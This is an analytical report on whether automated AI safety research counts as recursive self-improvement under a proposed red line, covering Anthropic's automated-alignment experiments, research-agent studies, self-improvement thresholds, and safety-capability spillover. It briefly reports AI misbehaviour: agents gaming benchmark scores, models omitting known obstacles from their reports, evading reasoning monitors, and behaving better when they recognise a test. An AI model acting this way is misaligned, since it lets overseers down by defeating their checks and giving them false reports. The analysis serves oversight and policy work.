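In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new data is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

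Sonnet 5 optimised the model against the same ten failures that the final score measured, whereas production training has to produce good behaviour generally. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The training method was already fixed, and Sonnet 5 could only create training data.

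The experiment resembles one step of a larger plan described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). In that plan, each generation of agents works out with human researchers how to align the next, and people delegate more of the research each time. Some of that research would be hard for people to check, unlike the benchmark results in this experiment.

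### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a score. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. The people who had written the paper, and had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

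The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August study. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU time.

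The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agents regularly asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again, although each had more than half its model budget left.

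The same model had found methods in August that beat experienced researchers' ideas. The difference in scoring most likely explains the difference in results. In August, an agent learned soon after each training run whether its method worked, and it could use the leaderboard to decide which ideas to drop. Here it had to judge for itself whether a result was interesting, and whether a failed test had disproved an idea or was just too small.

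Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

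More recent tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026), published in October, makes the task somewhat easier: a scientist proposes a specific follow-up to an existing paper and lists the conditions it has to meet. Agents readily wrote what looked like follow-up papers, but none met the scientists' conditions. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier agents on an interpretability task: finding the features inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. The agents did much worse than the experts even though this task has numerical scores, so a score alone does not make a problem easy for agents.

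*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal to designing benchmarks, particularly to coming up with the ideas, and that research agents are not good enough at finding where another agent has gamed its score. Anthropic's experiments relied on people for the benchmarks, and the August study relied on Claude to find the cheating. A developer that scaled up such work would therefore need many more people to design and check the tests, even if it needed few to think of methods.

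### What a rival's analyst would notice

In both Anthropic experiments, AI agents designed training methods for other AI models, wrote the code, ran the training and used the results to decide what to try next. Capabilities research consists of the same activities. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) describes a family of tests in which agents improve a model through post-training. In one of these, according to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents train small language models to answer questions better. This task would be close to the August study if it were scored on deception instead of question answering. In the April experiment, the score also measured ability, because it counted how often the student judged answers correctly.

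The same methods are also becoming cheap for general use. In *Athanor* (2026), which cites the August study, agents carry out post-training from start to finish on public data for about $12,000 in computing and model usage. The paper predicts that this will become possible for "anyone who can score the behavior they want automatically" and has the necessary chips and model access.

An analyst watching from outside would see agents, GPUs and training runs, on the following scale:

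| Experiment | Agents | Models trained | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong, April | 9 copies of Opus 4.6 | Open model, 4 billion parameters | 5 days; under 2 hours per training run |
| One failure at a time, August | 5 copies of Opus 4.8 per failure | Open models, 2–7 billion | Up to 48 hours; one GPU for about 30 minutes per method |
| Ten failures together, August | 12 copies of Opus 4.8 per model | Open models, 32 and 72 billion | 7 days; 8 GPUs per agent |
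| Early Opus 4.8, August | Sonnet 5 | A frontier model before most of its alignment training | About 60 hours |

The open-model experiments were small. The week-long runs used 96 GPUs per model, a tiny part of a frontier datacentre, and trained models far behind the frontier. The experiments give little reason for alarm, apart from the evidence that the agents can do the work. That evidence matters for capabilities research too, and Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, "where feedback is easier to obtain".

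The work on Opus 4.8 would be harder to dismiss, because one Claude model spent 60 hours shaping the behaviour of a more capable one, at a stage of development that every frontier model goes through. Anthropic's researchers chose the ten failures, fixed the training method and set the rules, and the released Opus 4.8 had gone through the company's own alignment training. Whether that much human involvement keeps such a project from counting as recursion depends on how the red line is defined. A rival would also have to know about the work, all of which took place inside Anthropic.

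## Deciding whether a safety project counts as recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a recursion as a process in which AI systems have "broad license to design their successors" and human oversight is minimal. They do not say how much oversight would keep a project out of that category. Developers and commentators have proposed other definitions, but most measure how capable a model is or how fast a company is progressing, so they cannot be used to decide whether a particular safety project crosses the red line.

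Four questions can help an assessor decide whether a safety project counts as recursion: who chooses the research question, who checks the result, whether the result changes the next model that does the research, and how many agents work at once. By these criteria, a fully automated researcher crosses the red line and an AI that monitors other AIs does not. Agents that train models to be safer can fall on either side, depending mainly on what the developer does with the agents' results.

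### Definitions based on who does the research

In November 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, proposed distinguishing weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which Ball thinks has never happened. He supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on weak recursion, partly because every frontier developer relies on AI for monitoring, security and alignment research.

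Strong recursion is close to what MAIM's red line forbids. Weak recursion covers nearly everything else, from a coding assistant to a large group of agents running experiments for one human director. Ball's distinction therefore identifies the clear violation but does not distinguish among the many kinds of weak recursion, which include most automated safety research. His main guidance for those cases is that human control has to exist in practice and not only in name.

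The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, has a project on the same problem. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to tell routine AI development from true recursion, and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. If a configuration means the way a developer combines models, tools and people, it is better to inspect configurations than models, because the same model can write code for a person in one project and direct the research in another.

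Anthropic grades individual tasks. The 26% of model research and development that Claude was "leading" in August 2026 is supervised work at the level the company calls AL4. A rising share suggests that people are doing less of the work, but there is no natural threshold at which it becomes recursion, because people could still be choosing every research problem even at 90%.

### Thresholds for models and companies

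OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement:

- **High:** The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to meet a stated security standard.
- **Critical:** The model is capable of fully automated AI research and development. One indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI then has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

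These definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the current wording may differ.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from it that confirm the rating. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, and neither did any of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July.

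The High threshold describes an assistant, so the rating does not mean that Astra has crossed the red line. OpenAI used five evaluations for self-improvement:

- working out why a failed research experiment went wrong
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model
- improving an already-trained model on a given task
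- building a machine-learning model from competition data

In each case OpenAI supplies the problem. Good scores are therefore little evidence that Astra could choose its own research problems.

The gap between High and Critical is wide. A model rated High could be helping one person debug code or running a post-training project almost alone. Nearly all the automated safety research a negotiator would have to classify falls within that gap.

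The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold also triggers too late, estimating that about three years of progress could accumulate first. The arithmetic is plausible, since seven months of research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "generational improvement" or "several months", and for making self-improvement the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. It proposes a halt once models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months, as evaluated by an independent body. That threshold would be easier to measure, but it still tests a model's capabilities rather than the work a project is doing.

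Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a test for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to the same essay, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its share sale that it might meet its definition very soon. The evaluation organisation METR has since estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving roughly twice as fast as before, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Ball replies that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people specify most of them. If he is right, Anthropic could pass its own threshold through weak recursion alone.

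Conversely, a safety laboratory could run without people and leave the pace of capabilities research unchanged. Neither Anthropic's test nor OpenAI's measure of pace would detect this, but MAIM's definition appears to cover it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes common thresholds that apply regardless of who does the research. They are based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This approach avoids arguments about autonomy, but it does not address an autonomous project that uses a model below the threshold.

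### Four questions about a project

People chose the research problem in all of Anthropic's alignment experiments, and the agents chose the methods. This counts as human direction if the problem is specific, such as reducing sycophancy on certain benchmarks. People who ask agents to make the next model safer, or who approve a long list of questions that an AI has written, leave most of the choices to the AI.

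For now, people choose the problems partly because agents are bad at it. Salvaggio argues that training on answers a computer can verify has made models much better at code and mathematics but does not make them better at selecting hypotheses. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study support his argument. If models get better at choosing problems, developers will lose a practical reason to keep people in that role, and only a rule would keep them there.

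Checking means a person can reject a result before anyone uses it. Automatic scores replace part of this checking. Salvaggio quotes a line from a technical paper, "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". An assessor should therefore find out what the signal is and who examines it.

Reading an agent's own report is a weak check. According to the passages thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A meaningful human check would include examining the code and data and rerunning some experiments.

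Whether the result changes the next research model depends on how the developer uses it. A training method that an agent has only tested on a small open model doesn't change the next research model, but it would if Anthropic used it to train the next Claude, because Anthropic uses Claude for research. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same models for research and many other kinds of work, so almost any change to how they train a frontier model counts as a change to the next research model.

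The number of agents affects how fast research can go and whether people can keep up with it. Hendrycks and Khoja's clear case for sabotage involves a "huge fleet" of AIs, but they give no number. The ratio of AI work to human work, already about three to one at OpenAI, may be a better measure than a count, because it indicates how much each person would have to check. A count can also exaggerate the research effort. Salvaggio points out that the agents are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks, as Anthropic's did in April when they were not given separate starting directions.

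An assessor could combine the answers like this:

- If the result does not change a model that does research, the project is not recursion, however autonomous the agents are.
- If the result does change such a model, but people choose the questions and check the results, the project is AI-assisted research.
- If the result changes such a model and AI has taken over either the choosing or the checking, the project is borderline. States would need to agree beforehand how to treat it.
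- If the result changes such a model and AI does both the choosing and the checking, the project is a recursion. The number of agents then indicates how quickly a rival would need to respond.

A rival could object to the rule for projects that change no research model because the developer could start using the findings at any time. The rival could also object that an autonomous laboratory whose findings nobody uses is still doing fully autonomous AI research. This second objection is weaker, because the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe comes from AIs designing their successors, and unused findings produce no successor.

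### The test applied to five projects

| Project | Who chooses the question? | Who checks the result? | Does it change the next research model? | Agents at once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that flags bad behaviour in logs | People | People review the flags | Not unless the flags guide training | Potentially many | Not recursion |
| Automated red-teaming | People set the target; AI chooses the attacks | Automatic scoring, with human review | Only if the developer trains on the attacks | Few or many | Not recursion; AI-assisted if used in training |
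| Weak-to-strong agents, April 2026 | People; AI chooses the methods | A scoring server, then people | No | 9 | Not recursion |
| Agents that post-train models for safety | People choose the failures; AI chooses the methods | A scoring program and another AI, then people | Not in the August experiments; yes in routine use | 5 to 12 per project in the open-model runs | Not recursion as tested; AI-assisted or borderline in routine use |
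| Fully automated researcher | AI | AI | Yes | Possibly millions | Recursion |

The table assumes that people really do review the work where it lists them.

A monitoring project can be very large without being research. According to Infobae, OpenAI has built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them. Constantin puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour in existing models, but a rival that judged projects only by their size would find it alarming.

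The answer changes if a monitor's judgements are used in training. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the first of its models for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An AI that helps decide which behaviour training rewards helps shape the next model. The work still counts as AI-assisted rather than recursion if people decide what the AI looks for and check a fair sample of its decisions.

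In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An automated red-teamer might try thousands of prompts to get another model to help with a crime. The successful prompts are findings about an existing model, so collecting them is not recursion. But a developer can use them to train the next model to refuse, and the red-teamer would then have contributed to that model.

The weak-to-strong agents came closest to changing a research model in the trial of one of their methods on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's staff, not the agents, decided to run the trial.

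Agents that post-train models for safety are the hardest to classify. Sonnet 5's work on an early Opus 4.8 did not carry over into the released model. If Anthropic used Sonnet 5's training data for its next model, people would still have chosen the ten failures, and whether the project counted as recursion would depend on how people checked the agents' work. People can review the winning methods themselves when there are only a few agents, but they could not do so with thousands, and the project would then become borderline even if the technique stayed the same.

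A fully automated researcher counts as recursion by definition, but the system OpenAI plans for March 2028 may not. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes the goal of finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. The system crosses the red line if people only watch, but not if they choose the questions and can reject the results.

### Where the definitions disagree

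OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds cannot separate these projects. If one model ran all five, it would have the same rating in each. Anthropic's acceleration test has the same limitation, since it covers the whole company. The definitions based on who does the research do give different verdicts:

| Project | Weak recursion | AI-led work (Anthropic's AL4) | Strong recursion | MAIM's red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
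| Flagging bad behaviour | Yes | Unclear, as it is not research | No | No |
| Automated red-teaming | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Weak-to-strong agents | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Safety post-training | Yes | Probably | No, as it is only one stage of development | Only if people stop choosing and checking |
| Fully automated researcher | Yes | Yes, but without the supervision | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the fully automated researcher. For the weak-to-strong agents and for red-teaming, the main risk is a misunderstanding. A foreign analyst who reads that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research might conclude that a quarter of it is already recursion, though by Ball's definition and MAIM's, none of it necessarily is.

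AI agents could run the safety post-training of the next model, deciding which failures to fix, training the model and approving the result, while people still designed it and managed its main training run. This would not be strong recursion, because the AI would carry out only one stage of its successor's development. But it would probably cross MAIM's red line, which covers autonomous AI research whatever its purpose. Two states that both say they forbid recursion could disagree about this project, so a treaty would have to settle the case explicitly.

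### Why alignment research closes the loop

An alignment method is of little use until a developer trains a model with it. The method is usually needed most for the next, more capable model, which will then do research too, including alignment research. A successful alignment project therefore deliberately changes the next research model, while monitoring and testing can be useful without changing it. A rule against every project that changes that model would let developers automate their safety tests but not use the results of automated alignment research.

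This effect also matters for control, even if research does not speed up. OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, warns that a model could alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about its experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it got past the checks, it could weaken the safety measures for later models. Alignment research affects later models especially directly, because its output is the training that shapes how the next model behaves. A hidden flaw could make that model less trustworthy, and that model would then help align its successor.

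However, an assessor cannot treat every such effect as recursion. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed the line in September, because other models helped supervise its training. A red line that a leading developer had already crossed without consequences would deter very little. The assessor therefore also has to consider human choice and human checking.

The best place for the human check is probably the decision to use a method on the next research model. An inspector who saw only the April experiment could not have known whether its methods would reach Claude, because that depended on a later decision by Anthropic. Checking that decision is also much less work than supervising every experiment, since only ten of about 1,600 methods in August were winners.

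## Telling safety research from capabilities research

An outsider cannot reliably tell whether AI research is meant to improve safety or capabilities from anything they could examine. The best evidence is a measurement of how a safety method changes a model's general ability, but this requires access to the model, and the result cannot show how people will use the method later. A developer's stated aim, the content of the work and its output are weaker evidence, because the same experiment can serve either purpose.

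Safety research can unintentionally improve AI systems' general abilities, which is called a capability spillover. A rival that tolerates a developer's safety research may therefore face faster capabilities progress, even if the developer is honest.

### The history of human feedback

The best-known spillover came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write as a formula. People pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

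In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train versions of GPT-3, a language model that often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT later that year, and it became a standard stage in building commercial chatbots.

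Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* why such training can also improve capabilities. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy their preferences about summaries, answers and code can amount to making it more intelligent. Training for truthfulness has a similar problem, because a more truthful model may be more honest, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or more accurate. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration.

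RLHF is also still a safety method, since developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If asked about their purpose in 2017, its inventors would have answered honestly, but their answer would have been a poor guide to how companies would use it.

### Declared aim

A stated aim is the easiest evidence to collect, and it has some value. People who want a safer model tend to choose different problems from people who want a more capable one, and others can hold the developer to a public commitment.

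Work can easily acquire the label "safety research". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways this happens. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher often counts as safety research by default. To look responsible, companies publicise safety scores that rise with capability. Researchers also describe capabilities work as safety to win grants. Protection from sabotage would be a stronger motive for claiming the label than looking responsible or winning grants.

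MAIM's proponents know this problem well. Hendrycks contributed the idea for *Safetywashing*, and Adam Khoja, who later joined him in making the red line on recursion explicit, co-wrote it. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already rejected two common defences of safety groups that advance capabilities: that some safety problems require more capable models to study, and that a well-intentioned group should race ahead of its competitors.

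Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore probably give little weight to the label "safety research". They might give more weight to measurements, because *Safetywashing* argues that some safety goals are separable from capabilities and that researchers can use data to identify those goals. None of this indicates what Schmidt, Wang or any government would accept.

### Content of the work

An inspector who could read the code, the training data and the agents' instructions would see what a project was trying to improve. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire to help safety researchers assess their own papers. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes what appears to be a completed copy. One question is whether the work advances tasks that usually count as capabilities research. Another is whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning,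 planning, efficiency, executing clear instructions, research and recursive self-improvement.

These questions would flag projects that are safety research only in name, but also much real alignment research, because making a model do what its developers intend includes getting it to follow instructions. The researchers also answer the questions themselves. In the completed copy, the answer on general capabilities is that the work speeds up AI only as any comprehensive model of society might.

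Anthropic's August experiment differed from capabilities research mainly in its benchmarks and training data, so an inspector would have to see those to classify the project. Total computing use would not be enough, and even developers may be unable to break down their computing use by purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how companies divide computing power among research activities, but says that systems for classifying its use still need to be developed.

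### Output

Some research outputs can do little to raise a model's general ability. For example, a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards shows where the safeguards are weak but does not help the model reason better.

A training method is different because people can reuse it for other goals. The August agents usually tried to reduce sycophancy by training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A developer could use the same technique to train a model on its own correct answers to maths problems.

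Datasets can change purpose as well. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to support experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers now use it to measure capabilities. For instance, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two tests of a model's knowledge.

### Measured effect on models

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers test for spillover directly, by measuring a model's safety and general ability before and after applying a safety method. This test does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it can show that a method improves safety while leaving ability roughly unchanged.

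The August experiment checked only for losses in capability, but a rival would want to know about gains. Instruction-following dropped under every winning method, which is somewhat reassuring.

A before-and-after test covers only the models and abilities that someone chose to test. It would also miss a method whose main benefit to capabilities comes later, when another team adapts it.

Ren and colleagues examined a related question: whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. They worked in three steps:

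1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's capabilities score is c = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂, where the b's are its benchmark scores and the w's are the weights.
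3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

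Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
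| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

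"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could raise its score on these benchmarks simply by training a larger model, and present the increase as progress on safety.

A high correlation means that more capable models score better on a safety test, so a higher score is poor evidence that safety research took place. The correlation does not prove that work on the safety problem makes models more capable, because these figures do not measure spillover directly. A strong negative correlation means that the problem got worse as models became more capable, so ordinary capabilities research was not solving it.

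The correlation between safety and capabilities scores can also depend on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so it can help compare calibration methods on one model but is misleading for comparing calibration across models.

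Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capabilities. People make similar cases for research on resistance to tricky text and research on resistance to jailbreaks. Yet ANLI, a benchmark of deliberately difficult language questions, had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities, while all the jailbreak tests correlated negatively. This is a reason to distrust classifications of research based only on its description.

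### What later studies found

Later studies broadly support these findings but show how much they depend on the method of measurement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and analysed 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

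The bias test BBQ shows how this can happen. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

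Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings across benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A correlation between a safety test and a capability test may therefore partly reflect a shared scoring format.

Wang and colleagues studied tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. Across 20 models, scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge's headline metric, but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes. The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. A model that labeled every record unsafe would have scored higher on the headline metric than five of the 21 models with valid results.

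These results are exploratory and come from 2024 and 2025 models, but they show how easily a small sample can mislead. A developer and a rival could each pick a metric or set of models that supports its case. Measurements can settle their dispute only if both accept the tests before seeing the results.

### Spillover by kind of safety work

Spillover into capabilities is probably highest for training methods, followed by interpretability, evaluation, monitoring and security. This order is a judgement, because direct measurements are scarce. Ren and colleagues left interpretability and anomaly detection out of their study because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

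**Training methods** change the model itself, so safety training can also make a model more capable. The size of this effect depends largely on the goal. It can be large for RLHF, which trains a model to give answers people prefer and so rewards general ability. Training a model to resist jailbreaks, or removing its knowledge of weapons, has a narrower goal that greater ability does not achieve by itself.

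**Interpretability** can reveal hidden goals or deception, but understanding how a model works may also help developers improve it. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that interpretability and alignment research can both improve capabilities. He gives no measurements, so interpretability's place in the order is the least certain.

**Evaluation** does not change a model unless someone trains on the results. It can still advance capabilities because benchmarks give researchers a target, and progress on a benchmark such as GPQA is progress in capabilities. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is a less useful target for general research, though it also reveals what the model can do.

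**Monitoring** research can be separable from capabilities research. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate image-recognition models tended to be better at anomaly detection, the ability to flag unusual inputs, but that researchers could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. Monitors that have to understand what an agent is doing are harder to separate. On R-Judge, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records had a 0.71 correlation with general knowledge, so using a more capable model is one way to get a better monitor.

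**Security** research is arguably the easiest kind to separate from capabilities research when it means protecting model weights, controlling access or isolating a datacentre. Ren and colleagues point out that it is easier to tell a security improvement from a performance improvement in ordinary computing. Training AI systems to find software vulnerabilities is not separable in this way, because the same skill helps attackers.

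The best evidence that some safety properties are separable from capabilities comes from tests of harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation between the two was still 0.72 across 19 models. The tests appear to measure something in common besides general knowledge, although the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

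Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An assessor would need both refusal rates to know whether a safety method had improved a model's judgement or just made it more cautious.

### The asymmetry argument

Automation may speed up capabilities more than safety, even if every project is labelled correctly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers may be unable to tell whether it is becoming safer.

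*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that capabilities research often has scores that an automated researcher can optimise, and that a model cannot easily fake a correct answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the top score rose from about 20% at its release in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Most alignment research has no comparable scores, because it is hard to define and measure properties such as not deceiving people, not seeking power and accepting correction.

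Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better. In about 1% of test transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it was being evaluated, but probes of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of this awareness, misbehaviour increased modestly. A good score on a safety test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

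Lermen's last reason is that alignment raises conceptual questions that more experiments would not obviously resolve, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. He adds that automated supervision requires a trustworthy AI supervisor, which alignment research has yet to produce.

Desai and colleagues' results support the claim about measurement. Capability benchmarks in the same category generally ranked models similarly, while safety benchmarks in the same category often ranked them differently. They caution that the differences may arise because safety covers many different things, not because the tests are bad. Either way, an automated researcher that optimised one safety score could not count on improving the others.

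But some safety goals are measurable. Researchers can count successful jailbreaks, sycophantic answers and refusals of harmless requests. In August, Anthropic's agents improved models on all ten failures they worked on. Capability scores are flawed too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that test questions leak into training data, models soon reach the maximum score, and benchmarks leave out the ambiguous goals of real research. They also suggest that automating routine work could give human researchers more time for oversight.

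These replies weaken the asymmetry argument but don't refute it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and keep changing. They class making current AIs follow instructions as a tame problem and controlling a recursion as a wicked one. The measurable successes so far are mostly on tame problems.

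A measurable safety goal may not be separable from capabilities. MT-Bench and jailbreak tests both produce a score that an agent could optimise, but only MT-Bench scores rise with general capability.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI's speedup of safety research differs from its speedup of capabilities research. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AI had raised productivity more in safety teams or in other teams. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers only capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies compare AI performance on safety and capabilities research tasks, which would require more tests of work such as interpretability and red-teaming. They also propose a simpler check, in which companies regularly ask staff how much AI speeds up their work and compare the answers of safety teams with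 those of the teams that train new models.

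## Deciding whether automated safety research should be exempt

On safety grounds alone, there is a strong case for protecting automated safety research that people direct and check, but so far only a weak one for exempting fully autonomous work. People can already supervise research whose results they know how to judge, so an exemption for autonomous work would matter mainly for research they cannot judge. That is also where AI agents are most likely to make serious mistakes that nobody notices.

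### The case for an exemption

Dean Ball argues that making AI safe would become far harder, perhaps impossible, without AI as a tool. Most of the uses he has in mind are AI-assisted work, which the red line allows. His argument is a good reason for the red line to clearly permit such work, but it does not show that safety research has to be autonomous.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a fuller argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He starts from two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capabilities research and another in which it speeds up safety work. If AIs do the capabilities research while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans, he expects disaster, unless the safety problem turns out to need very little work.

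He therefore wants people to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. This is AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. His argument for building it has three steps:

1. A safe superintelligence could itself do expert-level alignment research, so an alignment MVP cannot be harder to build than a safe superintelligence.
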